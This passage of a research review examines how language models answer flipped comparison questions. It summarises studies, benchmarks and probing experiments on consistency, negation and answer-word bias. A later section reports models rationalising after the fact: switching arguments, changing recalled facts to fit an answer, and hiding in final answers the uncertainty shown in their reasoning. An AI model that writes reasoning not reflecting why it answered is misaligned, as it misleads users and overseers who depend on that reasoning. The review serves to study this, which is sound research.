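Good wrong options are hard to write, so Balepur and Rudinger found the pairs among 7,611 existing questions from six commonsense tests. They linked two questions whenever the right answer to each was close in meaning to a wrong option for the other. A matching algorithm then picked as many linked pairs as it could without using any question twice, which gave 820 questions.

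They tested 12 models of the time, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Many scored above chance on the original tests when they saw only the answer options. But when the models saw the questions as well, their ranking on the paired test was nearly the same as on the originals. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and a tau of 0.88 means that about 62 of those pairs were in the same order on both tests.

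Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the models owed its high rank mainly to the options. The models may still have used the options, however. If all 12 had relied on them to the same degree, the paired test would have lowered all their scores without changing the ranking. The scores are hard to compare across the two tests because the paired questions had two options each and the originals had up to eight.

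Their argument also limits what an options-only test can show about rivers. Given just the names "Thames" and "Vilyuy", a model might choose the Thames because it has no other basis for choosing. It could still compare the lengths when given a question. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to ask both which river is longer and which is shorter.

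## Does the model ignore the comparing word, or has it never learned it?

A model can also name the Nile twice because it compares the two lengths each time and then answers as if "shorter" meant "longer". The repeated answer is right for the original question, a pattern that Asai and Hajishirzi took as a sign of surface matching, even though this model did compare the rivers.

A model could give identical answers to flipped questions for at least two reasons. It may never have learned what "shorter" means in such questions, or it may know the word but give it too little weight when choosing an answer. Defining the word should help more in the first case.

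### Changing the facts as well as the question

A flipped pair of questions can't show whether a model compares the values but ignores the comparing word, or matches the phrasing and compares nothing. To tell which, a researcher has to change the values too. This is easy when the question comes with a passage. In the example from Ray Choudhury and colleagues, the passage says *Blind Shaft* was released in 2003 and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* in 1932. Swapping the dates makes a second passage, and asking both questions about each passage makes four prompts.

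| Account | Earlier? | Later? | Earlier? (dates exchanged) | Later? (dates exchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves the comparison | Fu Manchu | Blind Shaft | Blind Shaft | Fu Manchu |
| Compares the dates but ignores the comparing word | Fu Manchu | Fu Manchu | Blind Shaft | Blind Shaft |
| Matches the phrasing and titles | Fu Manchu | Fu Manchu | Fu Manchu | Fu Manchu |
| Uses the comparing word but not the dates | Fu Manchu | Blind Shaft | Fu Manchu | Blind Shaft |

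The model that ignores the comparing word and the model that matches phrasing give the same answers with the original passage. Their answers differ only when the dates change. The dates should also vary from pair to pair, because a model could find the earlier film in this passage by looking for a year that starts with "19".

Nobody can swap the lengths of the Nile and the Danube in a model's memory. So for questions without a passage, the nearest substitute is to ask about many pairs like the Thames and the Vilyuy, each in both orders.

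### A small model that mostly chose the earlier date

A 2022 result from Ray Choudhury and colleagues fits the second row of the table well, although they didn't exchange the dates. They trained five BERT-family models on 23,000 comparison questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question came with only the two or three sentences needed to answer it, and the whole set of questions used just six different comparing words.

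Three of these words, "earlier", "first" and "older", refer to the earlier date, since the older of two people was born first. The other three, "later", "younger" and "more recently", refer to the later date. The words for the earlier date were 2.1 times as common in the training questions as those for the later date.

The smallest BERT got 87 percent of the original questions right when they contained one of the common words, and 28 percent when they contained one of the others. The second figure is far below chance, so the model usually favored the wrong name. When the question asked for the later date, it seems to have mostly given the name with the earlier date.

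This habit also accounts for the model's overall scores. If the common words were as frequent in the test questions as in the training questions, a model with these two accuracies would correctly answer about 68 percent of the original questions and 47 percent of the flipped ones. Its actual F1 scores were 68.2 and 45.3.

So the smallest BERT seems to have used the dates and mostly ignored the comparing word. It could instead have relied on something else associated with an earlier date, such as sentence order, and only a test with the dates swapped would show which it used.

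Whether the model had "never learned" the rarer words depends partly on what "learned" means. It had seen them in about 7,000 training questions. Those were enough for the next-larger BERT model, which trained on the same questions and scored 97.4 on the originals and 96.5 on the flips.

### Comparing words that were missing from training

The larger models had little trouble with flips that used familiar words. Ray Choudhury and colleagues then replaced the comparing words with expressions that didn't occur in the training questions, such as "more junior" for "older" or "subsequently" for "earlier".

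| Model | Original questions | Flips with familiar words | Flips with unfamiliar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

(Scores are F1.)

They concluded that the models had learned particular words rather than the general principle of comparison. A person who can say which of two people is older can also say which is "less junior" without extra training.

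The drop is probably smaller than it looks, though, because some of the new expressions don't reverse the question. They replaced "first" with "less recently", but the film that came out less recently is the one that came out first. They also used it as one of three replacements for "earlier", which has the same problem. Unless someone corrected the answer key by hand, even a reader who understood these questions perfectly would be marked wrong on all of them.

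The share of faulty questions depends on how common each word was. If "earlier", "first" and "older" were equally common, and so were the three replacements for "earlier", about 30 percent of the test would be faulty and a perfect reader would score about 70. The true share is probably lower, since RoBERTa scored 77.2, but faulty questions could account for much of its drop. They can't explain why the smaller models scored lower than RoBERTa on the same questions.

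The smallest BERT did better with unfamiliar words than with familiar ones, perhaps because the new words left it closer to guessing on questions it had been getting systematically wrong.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to measure how much each model relied on the comparing word, using two methods. One hides a word and records how much the prediction changes. The other uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in a word's internal representation. For pairs that a model got fully right, they checked whether the comparing word had significantly more influence than words such as "which" and "or". It did in 67 percent of cases for RoBERTa and 16 percent for the smallest BERT by the hiding method, but in 34 and 86 percent by the gradient method. The two methods disagree so much that neither is much help in deciding whether a model ignores the word.

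### How much of the 2020 result does training explain?

RoBERTa broke the symmetric rule on 65.2 percent of HotpotQA comparisons in Asai and Hajishirzi's study. In the 2022 study, RoBERTa-large scored high enough on both wordings that, if we treat F1 as plain accuracy, it contradicted itself on at most about 2 percent of pairs.

The training questions are an obvious possible cause of the difference. Many of Asai and Hajishirzi's training questions weren't comparisons, and none had a flipped partner. All of Ray Choudhury and colleagues' training questions were comparisons, and both directions were common.

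But the tests also differed. The 2022 questions used only six comparing words, mostly about dates, while the 2020 flips covered many properties and sometimes just added "not". Asai and Hajishirzi noted that training on the added negations improved HotpotQA scores about as much as training on opposites, so the negated questions were a real part of the problem. Passage length matters less, since RoBERTa still scored 96.4 on the flips when Ray Choudhury and colleagues supplied full paragraphs.

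Better evidence comes from changing the training and keeping the test the same. When Asai and Hajishirzi added flipped questions to the training, violations fell to 6.3 percent, which closes most of the gap between the two studies. An experiment by Dua and colleagues suggests that extra training on comparison isn't enough without flipped questions.

### Training a model on both questions at once

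Dua and colleagues used T5-large, a model that writes its answer instead of marking a phrase in the passage. One of their passages describes two genera of plants, *Marsilea*, with about 65 species, and *Brabejum*, with one. The original question asks which genus has more species, and a program produced the flipped question by changing "more" to "less". These are their results on questions held out from training:

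| Training | Originals exactly right | Both right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All HotpotQA questions | 68.4% | 36.3% | 32.1 |
| Comparison questions only | 81.8% | 51.2% | 30.6 |
| The same, plus flipped questions | 84.9% | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| The same, plus a penalty on the wrong name | 87.1% | 85.4% | 1.7 |
| The same, plus contrastive training | 88.3% | 87.3% | 1.0 |

The last column shows the share of pairs in which the model got only the original right. That share hardly changed when the model was trained only on comparison questions. The model got better at comparison questions with the usual wording, but no better at following a change in the direction of the comparison.

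This reading depends on which questions the 81.8 percent covers, and it must cover only the originals. If it were an average over originals and flips, the 18.2 percent error rate could affect at most 36.4 percent of pairs, so the model would have answered both questions correctly in at least 63.6 percent of pairs. The reported figure is 51.2 percent. The figure of about 71 percent given earlier for this model comes from a separate test set. The both-right rates can't come from that set, because even the best model got only 77.1 percent of the originals there exactly right, and its both-right rate is 87.3 percent.

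Before it had seen any flipped questions, the model gave an answer roughly the same probability under both wordings. If it gave *Marsilea* a probability of 80 percent for "more", it typically gave *Marsilea* about 80 percent for "less". The comparing word made little difference, even when the model clearly favored one name.

Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer to each question separately. Contrastive training adds a term that compares the same answer under the two questions:

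log [ p(a | q) / ( p(a | q) + p(a | q′) ) ]

Here q is the original question, a is its correct answer and q′ is the flipped question. Training pushes the fraction towards 1. If the model gives *Marsilea* a probability of 0.8 under both questions, the fraction is 0.5, and raising both probabilities to 0.9 leaves it at 0.5. To raise the fraction, the model has to make *Marsilea* less likely for "less" relative to "more", so the comparing word has to affect the answer. Dua and colleagues found that the term works badly by itself because it doesn't penalize all the other phrases the model could write, so they combined it with ordinary training.

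They also found a way to get more out of a model without retraining it. In *joint inference*, a program writes the flipped version of whatever question it receives, gets the model's probability for each name under each question, and then assigns one name to each question so that the total is as high as possible. Here is an invented example:

| Name | Probability for "more" | Probability for "less" |
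|---|---|---|
| *Marsilea* | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| *Brabejum* | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Both questions get the answer *Marsilea* when answered separately. When the program considers them together, it picks the correct assignment, *Marsilea* for "more" and *Brabejum* for "less", because its scores add up to 1.05, compared with 0.95 for the reverse.

Joint inference raised the F1 score of the ordinary model from 79 to 85.5. Forcing the two answers to differ removes some of the contradictions by design, but that alone wouldn't make the answers more accurate. If the small differences between the two columns were random, the program would pick the wrong assignment half the time. The improvement means that the comparing word was already shifting the probabilities in the right direction, though usually not far enough to change the answer, so it is too strong to say that this model never learned the word.

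### What does a successful repair show?

A few thousand flipped questions removed most of the contradictions, but that doesn't prove the model could compare all along and only needed to learn which way to answer.

I don't think that follows.

As with RoBERTa, the model may just have learned to switch to the other name when the question contains "less". It would then still be using its original method, whether that was comparing species counts or relying on a surface cue, which it would now apply in both directions. Dua and colleagues' results are consistent with either method. Contrastive training raised accuracy on the original questions by only 6.5 points, while the both-right rate rose by 36 points, almost matching that accuracy. The same rules also produced the flipped questions for training and testing, so the model was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of flip.

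Finding the original fault requires examining the model before repairing it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, did this for a simpler comparison. They asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time. The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal state, and these identified the larger number 93 to 99 percent of the time.

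Mistral 7B nearly always gave the second number as its answer, so it was right exactly 50 percent of the time. Its answers alone showed a position bias and no sign that it had compared the numbers. Yet a probe could find the larger number in its internal state with 96 percent accuracy, and after further training on such questions, the model itself answered 96 percent correctly.

But a probe can overstate what a model has done, because if the model's internal state contains both numbers, the probe might do the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues checked this by using the model's state to estimate each number separately, then comparing the estimates. For four of the seven models, the probe trained on the comparison did much better than this, especially with close numbers, so those models had probably already done the comparison. They acknowledge that a probe can't show whether the model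 uses what the probe finds.

To find out, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complete sentences such as "The maximum of 3 and 10 is". They recorded part of its internal state while it processed 60 and 10, and copied that into its processing of 3 and 10. The model then answered 3 rather than 60, so the copied state must have carried the information that the *first* number was larger, and the model then looked up the first number.

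They traced this to a few steps. The model represents the size of each number along a single direction in its internal state, adds the two representations, and uses a small group of neurons to work out which number is larger. When they copied the state but prevented 12 of these neurons from responding to the change, the copying had much less effect on the answer.

All of these prompts are requests for the larger number. The obvious next experiment is to request the smaller one too. If a model gave the same number both times, and the same internal step had found the larger number's position each time, that would be good evidence that the model compared the numbers and then ignored the request for the smaller one. This experiment would be harder with rivers, because the model has to recall their lengths.

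### Asking which answer is worse

People now often use language models to judge which of two pieces of writing, or two answers to a question, is better. A researcher can flip the comparison by asking which is worse.

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, tested this on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers in which one is objectively better. GRP stands for Goal-Reversed Prompting, in which the judge picks the worse answer and the other one wins by elimination. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted a judgement as correct only if it was right both times. These are the results on 350 pairs:

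| Judge | "Which is better?" | "Which is worse?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |

All three judges did better when asked for the worse answer, including with a simpler prompt or a different set of answers. Song and colleagues suggest that finding one clear mistake may be easier than weighing two sets of merits, or that the question may counteract a tendency to be agreeable. They don't claim to have separated these explanations. Part of the gain came from judges changing their verdict less often when the order of the answers changed.

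The results don't rule out a judge that treats "worse" as "better", because the judges answered by choosing a label. The label for "A is worse" was "B>A", which in the ordinary version meant "B is better". A judge that overlooked the word "worse" and read the label in the natural way would therefore still get full marks. A fairer test of the comparing word would have the judge name only the worse answer. A judge that treated "worse" as "better" should then pick the wrong answer nearly every time it understood the pair.

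The accuracies also don't show how often a judge contradicted itself. GPT-4o could have answered both questions correctly on anywhere from 28 to 62 percent of the pairs.

Ahn and Yin do compare the two replies for each problem, the list of correct options and the list of incorrect ones, using this score:

inconsistency = 1 − F1(options listed as correct, options not listed as incorrect)

With two options, if the model names one each time, this score is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones, as in a flipped pair. With more options, it also penalises incomplete lists. If a model picks C as correct and then lists only D and E as incorrect, it hasn't contradicted itself outright, but it scores 0.5 because it left out A and B.

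The scores, averaged over three sets of problems, ranged from 40 out of 100 for GPT-4 to 80 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Ahn and Yin attribute much of this to trouble with negation. Across their six models, the scores correlated at 0.67 with error rates on a separate negation test. With only six models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time, and a generally weak model would do badly on both tests anyway.

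Their other evidence is better. When they added a sentence to the second prompt explaining that the incorrect options are the ones that aren't correct, GPT-4 became more consistent on maths problems. This would be expected if GPT-4 had not been interpreting "incorrect" reliably. But it may have interpreted the word correctly without inferring that it should list every incorrect option, which the added sentence makes clearer.

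### When there is no correct answer

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), Vardi and Sedoc apply the same kind of reversal, which they call *valence inversion*, to questions of judgement, such as whether it is harder to win a Nobel Prize or to become an astronaut. Another language model changes one word or short phrase, such as "better" to "worse" or "safer" to "riskier", and adds a short explanation. The model under test should then name the other option.

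Vardi and Sedoc used 100 questions and seven models. Inversion was one of several checks, along with repeating the question, reversing the order of the options and substituting close synonyms. If a model's preference changed in any of these checks, its recommendation got the lowest rating, "No Warrant". This happened on 25 questions for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They don't report inversion failures separately, but each one leads to this rating, so GPT-5.6 Sol failed the inverted version of at most 25 questions.

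None of the seven models seems to have ignored the comparing word altogether. They all passed every check on whether a motorcycle or a train is safer, so they all changed their answer when the question was inverted. The added explanation may have helped. But they all failed at least one check on whether an AI could more easily do the job of a software developer or a financial analyst, a question on which people were evenly split. More generally, every model changed its preference more often on questions that divided people. Many of the failures therefore probably happened because the model had no strong preference, and something like the order of the options decided the answer.

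A repeated answer is much harder to interpret when there is no correct answer to check it against. If a model names the same option as better and as worse, its answers contradict each other, but nobody can say which one is wrong. There are no original-only and flipped-only pairs to count, so McNemar's test can't be applied, and there is no way to tell whether the model favours the original wording. A model that consistently prefers the inferior option also looks just as good as a model that consistently prefers the better one.

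A contradiction may also be less of a fault when two options are about equally good. Vardi and Sedoc argue that a changing answer can then be a useful sign that there is little reason to prefer either. That reasoning is sensible for a choice between two careers, but not for whether the Nile is longer than the Danube, which has a factual answer.

One could use human answers as the standard instead. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends this for models that stand in for people in preference surveys, where the result depends on how one asks. To find out which form of a question better reflects people's values, one would have to ask those people the same questions. They would sometimes contradict themselves too, so one should check whether the models do it more often than people do.

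## Do models that reason in writing still contradict themselves?

Even models trained to reason at length before answering still contradict themselves, although the best of them do so rarely. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, usually helps with comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues found that it made the effects of fame and order negligible in the larger models they tested. When a model does contradict itself, written reasoning also lets researchers read the facts and arguments that came before each answer.

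Arcuschin and colleagues asked models yes-or-no comparison questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina. They also asked each question with the two things swapped, and some models answered "no" both times or "yes" both times.

### What does a repeated "yes" or "no" rule out?

Naming the Nile twice favours the same river both times, but repeating "no" favours each place in turn. A model that says "no" when asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro implies that the salt flat is further south, and saying "no" again to the swapped question implies that the river is. A model with a fixed view of which place is further south would change its answer after the swap, whether it based that view on knowledge or on the places' fame. Answer-word bias therefore predicts repeated answers here, while an entity prior doesn't.

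A model might also answer "yes" to "Is X larger than Y?" in both orders because it treats whichever thing comes first as having more of the property. To distinguish this habit from a general tendency to answer "yes", a researcher also has to change the comparing word, for example from "larger" to "smaller". Arcuschin and colleagues asked all four versions of each question, such as these about Lota, in Chile, and Buffalo, which has the larger area.

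| Account | Is Lota larger? | Is Buffalo larger? | Is Lota smaller? | Is Buffalo smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves the comparison | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prefers "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prefers "no" | no | no | no | no |
| Assumes the first-named place is larger | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reads "smaller" as "larger" | no | yes | no | yes |

The swap test compares only questions with the same comparison word, so a model that reads "smaller" as "larger" passes it. The model changes its answer after every swap, even though it gets both "smaller" questions wrong.

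Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in the two models whose answers they charted, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, the leaning towards "yes" or "no" depended on the property and the comparing word. For some properties, the leaning was similar for both comparing words, as expected if a model simply tends to give one answer. A leaning that reversed between "larger" and "smaller" would suggest an assumption about the item named first. They call both patterns an implicit bias towards yes or no.

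### How they selected and flagged pairs

The questions came from a dataset of facts about places, people, films, books, songs and news articles, and covered 29 properties. To make them hard, Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model rate how well known each thing was from 1 to 10, kept only those rated 5 or lower, and chose pairs whose values differed by 5 to 25 percent of the property's full range. They also required at least two web sources for each value.

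GPT-4o then checked each question for ambiguity, first alone and then together with its swapped version. The researchers inspected samples by hand and revised this filter five times. They ended up with 4,834 pairs, each with one question whose answer was "yes" and one whose answer was "no".

They tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times because they ran it with different amounts of reasoning. They also tested a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model had to think step by step before answering, and gave ten answers to every question. The researchers flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

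1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions with the same property and comparing word, the model's share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from 50 percent.
3. The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

The accuracy condition is the same as requiring one word in at least 15 of the 20 answers. Suppose the model is right with frequency p on the question whose answer is "yes", and with frequency q on the one whose answer is "no". It then says "yes" 10p times to one and 10(1 − q) times to the other:

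number of "yes" answers = 10 + 10(p − q)

This reaches 15 when p exceeds q by 0.5. A model could therefore answer one question correctly all ten times, guess on the other, and still have the pair flagged.

The other two conditions exclude contradictions that go against the model's general leaning. This makes the count conservative, but it also means every flagged pair fits answer-word bias by definition, so the number of flagged pairs isn't evidence that answer-word bias caused them.

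### How often did the models contradict themselves?

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
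| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself less when it could think at length before answering, and DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason, contradicted itself less than DeepSeek V3. But all the models wrote out some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would contradict themselves without any.

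The 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is two pairs, and is partly due to the model not answering. With the small thinking budget, it failed to give a clear "yes" or "no" at least once in ten tries on 27.1 percent of questions, compared with 6.5 percent with the large budget. About 80 percent of the pairs flagged at the large budget included a question that the model had sometimes declined to answer at the small one. More thinking seems to have led it to attempt questions it didn't have the facts to answer.

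Newer models weren't always more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking contradicted itself about four times as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a rate of 0.45 percent, although the two models were similarly accurate.

A model can be flagged even if it is only guessing. A guesser that said "yes" 60 percent of the time would say "yes" at least 15 times out of 20 on 12.6 percent of pairs, close to GPT-4o-mini's rate. But with five answers per question instead of ten, the guesser's rate would rise to 16.7 percent, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 13 percent. GPT-4o-mini's rate also stayed between 12.7 and 13.7 percent across the three temperatures tested.

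For the eight configurations with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 answers to each question in the flagged pairs. On average, 76 percent of a model's flagged pairs still met the conditions, so roughly a quarter of the original flags in these models were borderline cases or luck. The researchers didn't collect extra answers for pairs that had just missed being flagged.

The ranking of the models stayed the same under all 20 combinations of cutoffs tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled the answers of three models and agreed with the original labels 99.3 percent of the time. Longer responses weren't noticeably more likely to come from flagged pairs.

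Ambiguous questions are the most serious problem for the low rates. One of the researchers checked 200 pairs from the final dataset and judged 2 percent of them ambiguous, counting any doubtful case as ambiguous. Nine of the 16 configurations had rates below 2 percent, so ambiguous questions could in principle account for all of their flagged pairs, but not all of GPT-4o-mini's. Improving the filter during the project also lowered the rates from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent, which suggests that faulty questions had caused many of the earlier contradictions.

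Allowing the models to answer "N/A" lowered the rate in four of five models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 7.42 to 4.76 percent, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 13.49 to 12.81 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly, from 1.84 to 2.01 percent.

### What changed in the written reasoning?

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the question about the Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro 200 times in each order. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly said "no" 198 times. It usually compared latitudes, placing the river at about 23 degrees north and the salt flat at about 24 degrees south.

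When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, Gemini wrongly said "no" 126 times. In many of these responses, it argued that places on different continents are too far apart for one to be meaningfully south of the other. A model that always took this view could consistently say "no" to both questions. But Gemini raised this objection when comparing latitudes would have led to "yes", and compared latitudes when doing so led to "no".

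To check whether distance caused the contradictions, Arcuschin and colleagues made another 2,650 pairs in which places compared by latitude had nearly the same longitude, and places compared by longitude had nearly the same latitude. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.06 percent of these and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs.

They call the Ajay River case *switching arguments*. Gemini 1.5 Pro did something similar with the Californian ZIP codes 94531 and 95148. It wrote that ZIP codes increase from west to east when arguing that 94531 is further west, and that they increase from east to west when arguing that 95148 is. These arguments directly contradict each other, although the model used them in only two or three of the ten responses in each order.

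More often, the models *changed the facts*. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lengths of two novels, Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages whichever book the question named first. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer, it usually put that book at more than 800 pages, which led to "yes". When asked whether *House of Leaves* was longer, it put *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages in all ten responses, which also led to "yes".

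In another pattern, the reasoning was right but the final answer didn't follow from it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once placed Newport County on Rhode Island's eastern coast and wrote that Belknap County, New Hampshire, was west of that coast. It then concluded that Belknap County was not west of Newport County.

A language model sorted the flagged pairs by these patterns. The results below are for the models with the most flagged pairs. One pair can show several patterns.

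| Model | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Final answer didn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 14% | 8% | 94% |

The boundaries between the patterns are vague, and different language models agreed only moderately on how to sort the pairs. Still, the models clearly fail in different ways. Qwen 32B nearly always gave different facts in the two orders, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong final answer.

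In most of these responses, the model wrote out a comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared two page counts each time and correctly picked the larger. Its repeated "yes" shows that its answer depended on how the question was phrased, but doesn't show that the model matched the phrasing instead of comparing.

### Did the answer come before the reasoning?

Arcuschin and colleagues think the wording of the question makes a model lean towards "yes" or "no", and the model then writes reasoning to justify that answer. They call this *implicit post-hoc rationalization*. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that is settled before the written reasoning begins a *pre-committed answer*.

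They also name a rival explanation, that the wording affects which facts the model recalls. Asking whether *The Great Hunt* is longer might bring a high page count to mind, and the model might then reason honestly from it. In their own explanation, the leaning comes first and determines the page count.

A case involving Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how hard it is to separate these. The model correctly dated the Indian film *Taal* to 1999. When asked when another film, *Puratchikkaaran*, came out, it either said it didn't know or gave a date, and the dates ranged from 1987 to 2014. Only two of the ten dates it gave were before 1999. If it had picked a date the same way during the comparison, it would have called *Taal* the later film about a fifth of the time.

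When asked whether *Taal* came out later, the model said it did 25 times out of 25. When asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later, it said yes 23 times out of 25. So the wording influenced the date the model gave. The question may have suggested a date, or it may have suggested "yes" and the model then found a date to fit. The responses would look the same either way. The model expressed uncertainty in its thinking about a third of the time, but never in its final responses.

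One of their examples fits the rival explanation better. They asked GPT-4o whether Zhao E died earlier than Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. With the names in this order, GPT-4o always described Zhao E as a woman of the Han dynasty, which ended in 220. With the names swapped, it described a different person in seven of ten responses, usually a twelfth-century poet. Only three of the ten answers were wrong, so at least four responses changed her identity and still reached the right answer. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o changed her identity to justify an answer it had already chosen.

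Arcuschin and colleagues give two main arguments for rationalization. The first is that some contradictions don't involve different facts. Models with at least 30 flagged pairs switched arguments without changing facts in a median of 18 percent of those pairs. Differing recall of dates or page counts can't explain these cases. A broader version of the rival explanation could, because the wording might also affect which considerations come up, such as the distance between continents. Cases in which the reasoning was right and only the final answer was wrong are harder to explain this way, and they are common in several models.

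The second argument is based on the internal state of Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. The researchers trained probes to predict from this state how often the model would answer "yes" to a type of question, such as whether one book has more pages than another. They tested each probe on a property left out of its training. The best probe explained about 67 percent of the variation in "yes" rates between types of question.

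This shows that information about the leaning is present early, but the evidence is limited. The probe predicts an average for a type of question, not the answer to any one question. Eighteen of the 29 properties are latitudes or longitudes, so leaving out the latitudes of US cities still leaves eight other sets of latitudes in the training data. The probe could have learned that questions about north and south tend to get a certain answer. The researchers also picked the best result from many layers and positions in the prompt.

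Arcuschin and colleagues suggest testing whether the leaning affects the answers by strengthening or weakening the internal pattern that the probe detects. They also cite Cox (2025), who got models to change their answers and found that the models made up facts to support the new ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, give another reason to be cautious about evidence from a model's internal state. They had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Access to three kinds of tool for reading that model's internal state didn't improve the predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. The researchers didn't test the kind of probe used on Llama.

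Putting both page counts in the prompt would test the recall explanation more directly. If the model still answered "yes" in both orders, the reason couldn't be that it recalled the page counts differently each time.

### Caution or a liking for "no"?

A repeated "no" can also come from caution. Suppose a model has only weak evidence about which river is longer, the Breg or the Krka, and says "yes" only when its evidence is strong. It will answer "no" both when asked whether the Breg is longer and when asked whether the Krka is. A model biased toward answering "no" will do the same.

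We can tell the two models apart by asking whether it would be a mistake to call the Breg the longer river. The cautious model should answer "yes", because it doesn't accept the claim about the Breg. The model biased toward "no" should answer "no" again.

Questionnaire designers use the same idea to account for people who tend to agree with whatever they read, a habit called *acquiescence*. A personality questionnaire might include both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second is a *reverse-keyed item*, because agreeing with it lowers the score for talkativeness. Someone who agrees with everything then gets a middling score. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence shifts people's answers by around 10 percent. In English, the language models in that study tended to answer "no" instead.

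Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied reversed wordings to questions about tools. A typical question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice. Each question's evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The right answer is "yes" whenever the score is above zero.

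They then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(E − τ))

E is the evidence score, and σ again converts the result into a probability. The slope, a, measures how well the model distinguishes helpful tools from harmful ones. The threshold, τ, is the score at which the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". A positive threshold means the model answers "yes" less often than it should. Without written reasoning, 18 of the 21 models whose thresholds could be measured well had positive thresholds.

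To find out why, they asked 16 models the same questions in three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" is the answer in favour of using the tool. After converting the answers so that both wordings measured willingness to use the tool, they split each threshold into two parts:

- threshold for "wise" = t + b
- threshold for the reversed wordings = t − b

Here t is the amount of evidence required for the model to favour using the tool, and b is its bias toward the word "no". Averaging the two thresholds gives t, and half their difference gives b.

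| Model | Threshold for "wise" | Threshold for reversed wordings | Evidence needed (t) | Liking for "no" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.62 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | 3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |

The evidence scores run only from −3 to +3, so thresholds beyond that range show a direction but not a reliable size.

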